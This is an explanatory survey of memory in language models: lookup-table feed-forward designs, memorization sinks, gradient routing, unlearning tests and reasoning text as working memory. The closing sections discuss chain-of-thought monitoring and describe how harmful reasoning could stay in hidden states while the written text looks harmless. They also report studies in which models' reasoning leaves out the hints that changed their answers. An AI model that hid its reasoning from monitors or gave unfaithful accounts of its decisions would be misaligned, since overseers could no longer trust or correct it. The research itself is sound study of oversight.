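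The team also compared the designs at about 250 million, 750 million and 1 billion total weights. MemoryLLM performed worse than the ordinary model at each size, though the gap narrowed as the training data grew from 25 to 150 billion tokens.

Flex-MemoryLLM gives some of the feed-forward weights access to context again. A feed-forward layer in these models has about 8h² weights, where h is the length of the hidden state. Flex-MemoryLLM moves h², 2h² or 3h² of them into a linear module that receives the hidden state, and leaves the rest as a table. After 150 billion tokens of training, the largest version with 3h² weights moved performed nearly as well as an ordinary model of the same size (1.2 billion weights).

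So about five eighths of the feed-forward weights could work without context, with little loss in performance. This is good evidence that much of what these layers do concerns single tokens. But in the version people would want to use, part of every block again depends on a query that can't be read. That part is linear, so it should be easier to analyse than a full feed-forward layer, but the paper's study of clusters and tasks covers only the original MemoryLLM.

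### One entry for Marie and Pierre

Most facts depend on more than one token. In the ordinary models that Meng and colleagues studied, the middle feed-forward layers seemed to look up facts at the last token of a name, where the hidden state already combined the name's parts. MemoryLLM's feed-forward layers can't use that combined state. At "Curie", they add the same vectors whether the previous word was "Marie" or "Pierre", even though Marie was born in Warsaw and Pierre in Paris.

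The entry for "Curie" could make both cities more likely, and the one for "Marie" could make Warsaw more likely. Adding them would give the right answer here, but the entry for "Marie" would also make Warsaw more likely for Marie Antoinette, who was born in Vienna. To get all three right, some part of the model has to respond to the combination of words.

In MemoryLLM, only attention can combine information from different words, because it is the only part of the block that receives context. The separation may therefore move the opaque part of the computation into attention instead of removing it. The feed-forward table becomes a list of constants, and about 400 million attention weights have to handle every combination of words, including any fact that depends on two words.

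MemoryLLM could still be easier to understand as a whole if its attention layers took on only a little extra computation. An ordinary block has two parts that respond to context, while a MemoryLLM block has only attention. A researcher could therefore treat every feed-forward contribution as known and concentrate on attention, where anyone can log the share each token receives. Unlike Engram and the LMLMs, MemoryLLM removes a whole type of context-dependent computation from the core.

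The MemoryLLM paper doesn't analyse the model's attention layers, so it can't settle whether the computation that is hard to interpret has moved into them. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used on GPT-2 XL, would be a good way to start. If it has moved, attention should matter much more in MemoryLLM than in an ordinary model of the same size, especially for facts about people who share a surname.

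### How much context the other designs keep

The closest thing to evidence comes from designs that kept some context and measured the effect. *Mixture of Lookup Experts* (Jie, Tang and colleagues, 2025) had already turned parts of feed-forward layers into lookup tables to save GPU memory. In its model, MoLE, several experts receive only the token's starting vector during training and are then replaced with lookup tables. A router uses the hidden state to weight the experts' outputs, and a shared expert works like an ordinary feed-forward layer.

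In a small MoLE, giving the experts token vectors instead of hidden states lowered the average score on eight tests from 41.5 to 40.8. The drop was probably small because the router and the shared expert still received context. Jie and colleagues point out that later attention layers receive what the tables add, so a fixed entry can still influence how the model treats a word in different sentences.

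Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, tested more precisely where a feed-forward layer needs context. Their design replaces one of its three matrices with a table U that has one row per token t:

y = W_down( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ U[t] )

Here x is the hidden state, ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The token determines U[t], while the gate still depends on context. In a model of about 350 million weights, with a third of its layers changed this way, the average score rose from 49.7 to 50.9. Replacing the gate with the table instead lowered the score to 49.1. The differences are small, but they suggest that a feed-forward layer can take its content from a fixed table entry as long as context controls how much of each part gets through.

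Later designs let context choose among entries. *Mixture of Lookup Key-Value Experts* (2025) reports a validation loss of 3.108 for an ordinary model, 3.030 for MoLE and 2.999 for a successor that searches a cache of up to 512 entries. In *MoME*, Li, Sigal and Liao (2026) object that if each token has only one vector, the vector for "python" has to cover both the programming language and the snake. Their model stores several vectors per token and uses the hidden state to choose among them. In their examples, the model tends to use different vectors for different senses of a word, which would make the entries somewhat easier to label.

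The advantage was small, however. Adding a table with fixed vectors lowered the loss of an ordinary model from 0.8785 to 0.8633 bits per byte of text. MoME, with a table of the same size, reached 0.8611, so the fixed vectors alone provided 87 per cent of the improvement. *Memory Attention* (2026) describes a similar result from earlier work, in which fixed vectors for each token helped and adding context gave little further benefit in the deeper layers.

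These results are consistent if most of the information a model needs about a token doesn't depend on context, and ordinary layers elsewhere supply the information that does. All of the designs kept such layers. Three months later, most of Apple's MemoryLLM team also kept them in *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026), which adds token vectors to every block alongside the ordinary feed-forward layer. A router that depends on context mixes the vectors. TIDE improved on a standard transformer, but it lacks the readable query that was MemoryLLM's purpose.

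### Swapping Spain for Germany

STEM shows most directly that a token's entries affect the facts a model outputs. Sadhukhan and colleagues gave it the prompt "The capital of Spain is" and replaced the table rows for "Spain" with those for "Germany" in every layer that had a table. The prompt stayed the same, but the most likely next word changed from "Madrid" to "Berlin".

Swapping rows also works for names with different numbers of tokens. When the rows for "Czech Republic" replaced those for "United States of America", the model wrote a paragraph about Prague. When the rows for "California" replaced those for "United States", it wrote about Sacramento. To make the lengths match, the team pads the shorter name, repeats its tokens, uses only the most meaningful tokens of the longer one, or uses the average of the new name's rows at every position.

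The prompt still contained "Spain", and the model's first layer still received the ordinary vector for it, so the swapped rows must have a strong effect of their own. The paper claims "high reliability and low collateral change", but it gives only a few examples and reports no success rate or test of side effects.

The swap also changes which country the model responds to, without changing any fact about either country. If asked about Spain's language or currency, the altered model might well answer for Germany too. Editing a fact would mean, for example, changing Spain's capital to Barcelona while keeping its language Spanish, and the paper doesn't show how to calculate a row that would do this.

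The swap also doesn't show that the rows hold the facts. According to the paper, a STEM row acts as an address that selects content from the matrix W_down, which all tokens share. The row for "Germany" may encode little more than the token's identity, while "Berlin" comes from the shared weights. In that case, the table would be a readable index to knowledge that is as entangled as before. To check, one could train a model on text that never names Germany's capital, insert the "Germany" rows from a model that has learned it, and see whether the first model then answers "Berlin". The two models would first need compatible internal representations, which they might get by starting from the same partly trained network.

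Rare words are also a problem for any table whose rows are trained separately. *TIDE* estimates that over 200 billion training tokens, the rarest tokens in its sample would each receive about 1,700 updates and the most common about 1.7 billion. *Beyond N-gram* (2026) finds that most entries in large tables of tokens and phrases are rarely or never looked up and stay under-trained. A researcher can list every row in such a table, but many rows for unusual names may contain little but noise.

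MemoryLLM is less exposed to this, because all tokens share the weights that generate its table. An edit to the table would still be hard to confine to one person. Someone could overwrite the 24 entries for "Curie" to change Marie's birthplace, but the model would use the same entries for Pierre. Engram's longer keys allow an edit to target "Marie Curie".

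## Memorization sinks and related methods: separating memorised content inside the weights

MemoryLLM's table gives each token its own entries, while other methods reserve weights for a document or a topic. The developers decide before training where the content should go, but it stays inside the network as learned numbers. *Co-LMLM* contrasts this with its own approach of moving facts out of the model.

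Most of these methods come from research on privacy, copyright and dangerous knowledge, where the aim is to delete specific content without harming the rest of the model. They matter for interpretability because a researcher who knows where memorised text is stored could switch it off and study what remains.

### Why memorised stories are hard to cut out

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tested how hard it is to separate memorised text from the rest of an ordinary model. They trained a small language model on 20,000 simple children's stories, plus 100 others repeated 128 times each. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They then used two existing methods to find the neurons most responsible for the repeated text, and switched those neurons off. A neuron here is one position in a feed-forward layer's intermediate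 vector, so it corresponds to one key-value entry in the account by Geva and colleagues.

Removing the random strings did fairly little harm to the model's other predictions. Removing ordinary stories did more harm, and one of the two methods also had difficulty removing them. This may be because nothing else in the training text resembles a random string, while the model reuses what it has learned about stories in general when it memorises a story. Ghosal and colleagues prove that gradient descent is biased toward this kind of reuse in a simplified network, which suggests that ordinary training itself mixes memorised content with general abilities.

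### Neurons that only some documents use

Memorization sinks are neurons that a given document activates every time it appears in training, and that most other documents leave switched off. The method works as follows:

1. In each feed-forward layer, 70 per cent of the neurons are shared and always active. The other 30 per cent form a pool of sinks.
2. Every document gets an identifier, which a program can compute from its text. The identifier determines a pseudo-random selection of 30 per cent of the pool, so a repeated document always gets the same selection.
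3. When the model trains on a document, only the shared neurons and that document's sinks are active.
4. After training, the developers switch off the whole pool.

There are far fewer sinks than documents, so each sink serves many documents. Memorised text collects in the sinks without being labelled, because training on other documents weakens the memory of it less there than in the shared neurons. Suppose each time the model trains on a document, the memory of it strengthens by 1 unit, and every other document that uses the same neurons weakens it by 0.01. If the model trains on the document 10 times among 1,000 others, the shared neurons end up with 10 − 1,000 × 0.01 = 0 units. The document's sinks are active for only 30 per cent of the others, so they keep 10 − 300 × 0.01 = 7. Grammar and other patterns common to many documents don't fade from the shared neurons, because each document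 reinforces them.

Also, once the sinks predict a story well, the error is small, so training is less likely to store the story in the shared neurons too.

With the pool switched off, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, and better than a model that had never trained on the repeated stories. It had therefore learned something general from the repeated stories. Its loss on those stories rose from near zero to about two thirds that of a model that had not memorised them, so the shared neurons still held some of the text.

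The result was similar in larger models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained mostly on web text. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The method still worked when 10 per cent of the repeated readings had the wrong identifier, but much less well at 50 per cent.

These experiments measure word-for-word memorization, so they don't show what happens to facts. The shared neurons should learn a fact that appears in many documents in different words.

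### An address for every Wikipedia article

In that design, all the sinks stay off after training. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) instead keep the sinks available and select them by source, which can be an article, a publisher or a cluster of related documents. They call the models NULLs.

Their main model has about a billion weights and treats each of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles as a source. Each feed-forward layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sink neurons, and an article's title determines which 100 sinks it uses. Two articles share 1.25 sinks on average, and each sink serves about 75,000 articles. An article is therefore identified by a combination of neurons, much like a pattern in the distributed memory that Hinton and colleagues described. But here a random number generator seeded by the title chooses the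 combination, so anyone with the title can work it out, and articles on similar subjects don't get similar combinations.

To find out what the model could recall, the team turned sentences into fill-in-the-blank questions and computed

truth ratio = probability of the correct answer / average probability of plausible wrong answers

with a correction for the length of each answer. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.2 and the wrong ones average 0.05, the ratio is 4. A ratio above 1 counts as recall.

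The team then tested removal by activating the sinks of the most similar article in place of the removed article's own. The ratio for facts found only in the removed article mostly fell to near zero, while the ratio for facts that also appeared elsewhere hardly changed. The results closely matched those of a model trained from scratch without the article. Gradient ascent and NPO, which try to unlearn by further training, damaged the shared facts about as quickly as the facts they were meant to remove.

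It isn't clear where the surviving facts are stored. Because the test activated the sinks of the most similar article, a fact about Marie Curie could have survived in the sinks for Pierre's article instead of in the shared neurons. Switching off every sink would help settle this. The answer matters for interpretability because the shared neurons are meant to contain general ability without the details.

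Running the model also requires choosing which sinks to use. In the tests, the researchers supplied the correct article. A deployed model would need a search step to match each question with a source, so it would depend on search much as retrieval-augmented generation does.

The number of sinks per article mainly affected how much the model remembered. In tests on a quarter of Wikipedia, the average truth ratio for facts found in one article rose from about 1 with 50 sinks to 5.8 with 250. Removal worked about equally well throughout. On four general benchmarks, the main model averaged 56.0 per cent, compared with 55.5 for an ordinary transformer of the same size.

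### Steering a topic into chosen weights

Sinks rely on forgetting to sort the content. Gradient routing is more direct, because developers specify which data may change which weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. In its simplest form, training updates a weight w by

w ← w − η · m · ∂L/∂w

where η is the step size, L is the loss, and m is 1 if the current text may change this weight and 0 if it may not. The whole network still runs on every text. Only the learning is restricted.

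In one experiment, the team trained a model with 303 million weights and routed the word "California" to a single number in the hidden state. In layers 6 to 18, wherever the next word was "California", training could change only the weights that feed into that number. Afterwards the number was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the team had not routed. Increasing this number made the model write about California. This is one of the few cases where developers chose in advance what part of the hidden state would represent, although it came to represent more than the word they chose.

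Cloud and colleagues call the spread to related words absorption. Once a region contains useful features for a topic, the model also uses them on unlabelled text about that topic, so it is less likely to learn those features elsewhere. This could help when labels are incomplete. In one test, the team tried to remove what a small model had learned from stories that mention forests or trees, when only some of those stories were labelled. The usual method is to filter out the labelled stories and train on the rest, but the model then learns about forests from the stories the labellers missed. Training with gradient routing and then deleting the region removed more of what the model had learned, though it also made the model worse at other stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most robust method.

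In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a variant called Selective Gradient Masking. It blocks updates to the weights, whereas the original interrupts the gradient as it passes back through some layers' outputs. They used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia and compared it with two data filters. The weak filter dropped only biology articles, while the strict one also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For the same loss of other knowledge, Selective Gradient Masking removed more biology than either filter. Judging by the size of the updates, unlabelled biology text mostly changed the weights reserved for biology, which also supports the idea of absorption.

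Ghosal and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical of routing. They let the repeated stories update only one group of neurons and all other stories update only the rest. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one. Switching off the first group also worsened its predictions on new stories, and the harm grew as training went on. They attribute this to co-adaptation. For example, if an output should be 1 and the memorising neurons add 0.2 on every text, the other neurons learn to supply 0.8. Switching off the memorising neurons then leaves the output at 0.8.

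Absorption and co-adaptation probably have the same cause. A region that is active on all text can take over related content that nobody labelled, but the rest of the network then learns to depend on it. An experiment by Cloud and colleagues on a model with 700 million weights fits this. They routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 on specialised biology text and by 1.94 on general educational text, so the region handled much more than virology. After brief retraining on general text and then on two biology documents, the increases were 0.18 on the biology text and 0.03 on the general text. The lasting effect was mostly on the chosen topic, but the model needed retraining to recover its other abilities.

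*Memorization Sinks* avoids most of this dependence by keeping each sink off for most documents. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes GRAM, a later design that also leaves modules out of the computation. A core module learns general knowledge, and auxiliary modules learn particular capabilities. Labels on the training data determine which modules learn from it, and an operator can then run the core with any permitted combination of auxiliary modules. One setting controls how often auxiliary data may also update the core. Raising it makes the model better at the auxiliary capabilities but reduces the separation by putting more of them in the core.

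### Blocks of weights fetched by topic

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) at Apple use a similar arrangement to give a small model access to more knowledge. They combine an always-active "anchor" model with a bank of extra weights in four levels. The system fetches a block from each level to suit the topic, and each level is more specific than the last. A text about Curie might use blocks for science, physics, radioactivity and the history of radium.

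A block at level l is active 16ˡ times less often than the anchor model. If each fetched block at level l has sₗ weights, the sizes are

fetched = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄, whole bank = 16s₁ + 256s₂ + 4,096s₃ + 65,536s₄

With a million weights in each block, the model would fetch 4 million weights at a time from a bank of about 70 billion. Performance kept improving as the bank grew.

The explanation is the same one Ghosal and colleagues give for sinks. A block at the deepest level receives few updates, all from similar text, so later training doesn't erase what it has learned about obscure subjects. Blocks at the first level receive many more updates, and common facts dominate them. The hierarchy therefore sorts facts by how widely they appear in the training text. A researcher can list the blocks used for an answer and see which topics they belong to, but each block is still a set of learned weights.

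### Sorting the weights after training

All of these designs need special training. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried to separate memorised text from general ability in models that had already been trained. They used OLMo-2, a language model whose training data is public.

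The method depends on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised text, some directions have very high curvature, because a small change stops the model from reciting the text correctly. But each text depends on different directions, so when curvature is averaged over a large sample, these directions have lower curvature than those that many texts share. For example, if a direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in a thousand and zero for the rest, its average is 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1.

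Measuring the curvature of every combination of weights would be impossible in a large model, so the team used an approximation called K-FAC:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix W, record the vectors that enter it and the gradients on its output side.
2. Find the main directions vⱼ in which the input vectors vary, with strengths μⱼ, and the main directions uᵢ of the gradients, with strengths λᵢ.
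3. Rewrite the matrix as a sum of simple components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ and component (i, j) has a curvature of about λᵢμⱼ

4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60 per cent of the total, and delete the rest.

If the λ values are 4 and 1 and the μ values are 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first accounts for 60 per cent of the total, so the method removes the other three. In the 7-billion-weight model, the team edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

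The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised web passages that the model could complete word for word from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent. For famous historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. A rival method that learns from examples of memorised text did almost as well on the web passages, but the model could still complete 60 per cent of the quotations, which were not among the examples. The edit also made the model worse at predicting other text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

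The calculation doesn't require a list of memorised texts, although the team used one to choose the layers. Curvature may also be less essential than it seems. Deleting the weakest components in a standard decomposition of the matrices, which doesn't use the training data, reduced recitation to 3.0 and 17.5 per cent at a similar perplexity. The curvature method had a clearer advantage on the quotations in a smaller model, and in an image classifier deliberately trained on some wrong labels. After the curvature edit, the classifier reproduced 3.5 per cent of the wrong labels, down from 81.6 per cent, and was more accurate on new images.

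### Logic survives, arithmetic does not

Merullo and colleagues ran the edited language model on a range of other tests. Closed-book questions require the model to recall a fact, while open-book questions supply a text that contains it.

| | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |
| Formal fallacies | 54.0 | 52.0 | 96% |
| TriviaQA, open-book | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
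| TriviaQA, closed-book | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 23.4 | 15.8 | 68% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
| Object counting | 62.4 | 39.6 | 63% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40% |

Recall fell most for rarer kinds of fact. The model's accuracy was nearly unchanged on countries' largest cities but fell by 78 per cent on the chief executives of companies.

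The results for logic are consistent with the edit removing only memories, but the paper's example of improved logic is less convincing. The edited model correctly evaluated "False or not (True) and False" as False, where the original had answered True. But it wrongly applied "or" before "and", and incorrectly evaluated "False or not (True)" as True. Its final answer was still right because anything combined with False by "and" is False.

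Surprisingly, the edit impaired arithmetic even where the model still used the right method. One GSM8K problem involves finding the total of three flocks of 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and calculated the sizes of the second and third flocks correctly, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues see two possible explanations. The model may have memorised sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that it rarely uses for other text. Their method can't distinguish these, because a direction that few texts depend on has low average curvature, whether it stores a quotation or helps carry a digit. Testing the edited model on every sum of two numbers below 100 might help tell them apart. If the model had memorised the sums, the edit should mainly cause errors on those that seldom occur in the training text. If the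 edit had damaged a procedure, the errors should reflect its steps, for example by appearing mostly in sums that require a carry.

Both explanations are a problem for the idea of moving memory out and leaving reasoning behind. If the model looks up 80 + 160 in its weights, a core without memorised content would need a calculator or a table of sums to solve a word problem. If it has a procedure for addition, the curvature method misclassifies part of reasoning as memory. The damage to object counting, which few people would describe as recall, shows that the method divides weights by how widely the model uses them, which only partly matches the distinction between memory and reasoning.

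### Gone, or only suppressed

A model that no longer recites a text may still contain it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a way to find out. In general terms, it works like this:

1. Choose a set of facts to remove, such as people's birthdays, and divide it into two groups that give no clues to each other.
2. Apply the unlearning method to both groups.
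3. Retrain the model on the first group only.
4. Test it on the second.

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights by retraining the model on some facts and checking whether other, unlearned ones came back. Napoleon's birthday gives no information about Curie's, so if retraining on his brings hers back, the weights must still have contained hers, and unlearning had only stopped the model from producing it. They tested gradient ascent, training on false facts, and a method that scrambles the model's hidden states for the unwanted subject. Whenever the model remained useful after unlearning, retraining recovered at least 88 per cent of its original accuracy on facts from its initial training.

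A failure to recover the facts is less conclusive, because a stronger attack might succeed. As with TOFU, a better test is to compare the model with one that never saw the material, as Ghosal and colleagues did for NULLs. They trained one model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, treating the books as one source, and a second on the web text alone. With the books' sinks left out, the first model continued the opening sentence of the series with a passage about a city council. When the team retrained both models on some of the books' text, the models improved at predicting the rest at about the same rate. In an ordinary model that had unlearned the books through NPO, the same retraining undid the unlearning within ten steps. Automatically generated prompts also extracted no more text from the first model than from the second.

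This is strong evidence that the rest of the network doesn't hold the books, but the sinks still do. Leaving the sinks out protects the text only from people who don't have the weights. Anyone who does could activate the sinks again, and for the Wikipedia model, an article's title is enough to work out which ones to use.

Setting an article's sinks permanently to zero would prevent this, but other articles use the same neurons. With 100 sinks per article in a pool of 8,000, deleting 100 articles this way would zero about 72 per cent of the pool. Permanent deletion is more practical with a few large sources than with millions of small ones.

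The Goodfire edit changes the weights, but Merullo and colleagues don't claim that it fully removes memories, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

### What a known location is good for

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much the Wikipedia article on Marie Curie contributes to a model's answers about her. The only direct way to find out with an ordinary model is to retrain it without the article. With a NULLs model, the researcher can instead ask each question with the article's sinks active and then without them. If the probability of "Warsaw" as her birthplace falls from 0.6 to 0.1 without the sinks, the answer depended heavily on that article.

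Ghosal and colleagues suggest this use but have not yet tested how reliable it is. The results could mislead when two sources contain the same fact. If the articles on Marie and Pierre both mention Warsaw, leaving out either one may change nothing, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Leaving out the article removes only what the model didn't learn from other articles, so Curie's birthplace would probably remain, as it could in Co-LMLM's database. Developers must also choose the units of removal before training. If they defined their sources as publishers, they couldn't later remove a single article.

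Knowing where the weights for an article are doesn't show a researcher what they contain, either. The researcher can list the 100 sinks in each layer that belong to Curie's article, but can't read "Warsaw" in them or change it to "Vienna". To find out which facts the sinks hold, the researcher has to question the model with them on and off, and will learn only about the facts those questions cover.

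## Reasoning text and memory files: working memory that people can read

Working memory can be easier to inspect than the learned weights in an article's sinks, which nobody can read, because many language models now write it out as text. Before it answers, a reasoning model produces a chain of thought, a text of intermediate steps. Each token goes back into the model's input, so later steps can use earlier results. The text is therefore a store outside the core that the model fills as it runs, much as the DNC filled its rows with decimals.

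Anyone can read the words, but the core may not use their plain meaning. A model could write "carry the 1" and then compute the next digit from something else in its hidden states. There is much stronger evidence that people can read the words than that models use them as a reader would expect.

### Why long calculations need written steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each new token takes one pass through them. If a calculation needs more steps in sequence than the layers can perform, the model can't finish it in one pass.

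In 58,746 + 41,254, the ones column adds up to 10 and carries 1 into the tens, which then also add up to 10, and so on through all five columns, giving 100,000. If the second number were 41,253, nothing would carry and the answer would be 99,999. A model that writes the answer from the left therefore has to work out the carry from the far right before it can write the first digit.

If each carry took one layer, a model with 24 layers could add numbers of about 24 digits in one pass, but not 50. If it instead works from the right and writes out each column, such as "6 + 4 = 10, write 0, carry 1", each pass only has to handle one column and the previous carry. A real model may need far fewer layers, because addition has shortcuts that work out many carries in parallel. Other calculations, such as some long chains of instructions that each depend on the last, have no known shortcut of this kind.

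Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Attention can fetch hidden states from previous positions, but only a written token can carry a result from the last layer back to the first. A 24-layer model that writes 100 tokens can therefore carry out up to about 2,400 layer-steps in sequence, compared with 24 if it writes nothing.

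The model also has working memory outside the text. Later positions can attend to the hidden states computed at earlier ones, so the model may store part of an intermediate result in these vectors, alongside the words.

### Saving results in a table

*Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* describes RCMEM, which lets a model save results in a separate table. RCMEM builds on an earlier method, PENCIL, in which the model marks the start and end of each sub-problem. A program deletes the intermediate steps from the context and keeps only the answer. This saves space, but the model has to solve a sub-problem again whenever it recurs. In RCMEM, the model can also write a command to save a value at a named address or read one back. A program carries out the command and, for a read, inserts the stored value into the text.

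The main test was the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. If P(n, w) is the best value that the first n items can give within a limit of w, then for an item that fits,

P(n, w) = max( P(n−1, w), P(n−1, w − weightₙ) + valueₙ )

Suppose the third item weighs 2 and is worth 3, and the limit is 5. If P(2, 5) is 4 and P(2, 3) is 2, taking the item gives 5 and leaving it gives 4. The model writes P(3, 5) = 5 to the table and can read it back if another branch of the problem needs it.

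The researchers trained models with 0.4 to 25 million weights on program-generated solutions. With ten items and a 256-token context, the largest model solved 96 per cent of the problems, compared with 66 per cent for PENCIL, and took less than half as long. The benefit depends on the algorithm having to solve the same sub-problems repeatedly. In a shortest-path task without such repetition, the table roughly tripled the time and didn't consistently improve accuracy.

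A person can read every entry, mainly because the training solutions used a fixed notation. An accidental result also gives some evidence that the core uses the values it reads. In one version, the smallest model sometimes tried to read an entry that didn't exist, and the program returned an invalid value. The model solved 28 per cent of six-item problems in that version, compared with 68 per cent when the program removed such reads and let the model continue. A more direct test would change one correct entry and check whether the answer changes as the formula predicts, but the paper doesn't report one.

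With ten items, a model with about 3 million weights gave the right answer 92 per cent of the time, though only 34 per cent of its tokens matched the reference solution. The comparison goes position by position, so one extra token near the start can misalign everything after it, and the low match doesn't mean that two thirds of the steps were wrong. Checking each equation separately would give a better measure of how many steps were right.

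### Notes that outlast a session

In an agent, a language model works through a task over many steps, usually with tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Many deployed agents keep notes in ordinary text files. The model might record a user's preferences or the command that runs a project's tests, and a program puts the notes back into the model's context in a later session. The RCMEM paper mentions a more elaborate design, the Unified Memory Agent, which combines a short summary with a larger bank of entries that the model can create, read, update and delete.

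These files do unusually well on the test of exclusivity, at least for what happened in an earlier session, because usually the weights don't change between sessions and the hidden states aren't kept. If someone deletes the note about the test command and no other record contains it, the agent has to work out the command again. People can also correct a note in any text editor.

The notes may still explain little. A note such as "don't use the old database" leaves out the reason, like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline. As with retrieved passages, having a note in the context also doesn't prove that it affected a decision. Someone could check by removing the note and running the task several times.

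### The case for reading a model's reasoning

Korbak and colleagues propose using the written reasoning for safety. A monitor, usually another language model, would read it and flag signs that the system intends to misbehave. They argue that because a transformer has a limited number of layers, it has to use its chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand this memory by default because the model learned to write from human text. If the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, such as planning a cyberattack, some of that reasoning should appear in the text.

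This argument covers only tasks that the model can't do without writing out its reasoning. On easier tasks, the model may still write out its reasoning, but it doesn't need to, and further training could change that. Even on hard tasks, only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text. The harmful part might be short enough to stay in the hidden states while the text looks harmless.

Korbak and colleagues also list ways the reasoning text could become less useful. Training that rewards only correct final answers could lead a model away from ordinary English. Rewarding reasoning that looks good could make the text a worse record of how the model reached its decision. New architectures could let models do more of their reasoning without words.

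*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking the legibility and coverage of a model's reasoning text. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Both measures are useful, but a text could score well on both without having produced the answer. A model might reach an answer in its hidden states and then write a clear, complete argument for it.

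### Whether the text includes what changed the answer

Experimenters can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They ask a question with and without a cue that points to a particular answer, and if the cue changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the cue's influence. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described this influence in 59 per cent of such cases, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

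In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and in 10,276 cases the model changed its answer to the one suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, and model size predicted it poorly.

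A second method searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. For some kinds of hint, the two methods' results differed much more.

| Hint | Claude's judgement | Key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain it | 69.9% | 60.4% |
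| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor is probably a matter of definition. If the reasoning mentions the professor's opinion but then gives other grounds for the same answer, it contains the key phrase without presenting the opinion as the reason. A reader could see the opinion mentioned and still misjudge how much it affected the answer.

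Someone who reads only the final answer would miss most of the cases where the reasoning text mentions the hint. By a rougher keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned it, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases where a model argues for the same answer to two questions that logically require different ones, such as "yes" to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

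Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, edit ordinary prompts to find out what drives a model's behaviour. In one example, they asked the model Qwen3-8B to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first in the list, the model chose it in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The reasoning was readable, but it left out the most important cause, which was the show's position in the list. This is a single example, and the paper doesn't estimate how common such cases are.

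### Writing on after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested when a model settles on its answer. They cut its reasoning off at different points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They trained a small classifier, or probe, on the model's hidden states. They used a prompt to force the model to answer immediately. They also used a second language model to identify from the partial text which answer, if any, the first model had settled on.

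On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe and the forced answers were far more accurate than the reader early in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's hidden states and its text revealed the answer at nearly the same rate. The difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader improved was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1. This contrast fits the argument that models need written steps for hard problems. It was weaker for another model, GPT-OSS, whose figures were 0.435 and 0.227.

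Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens on MMLU and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Much of the text on easy questions was therefore unnecessary for the answer. Boppana and colleagues call this text performative, which may be slightly unfair, because a model could favour an answer early and use the remaining text to check it. Such a check can be useful even though it often leaves the answer unchanged.

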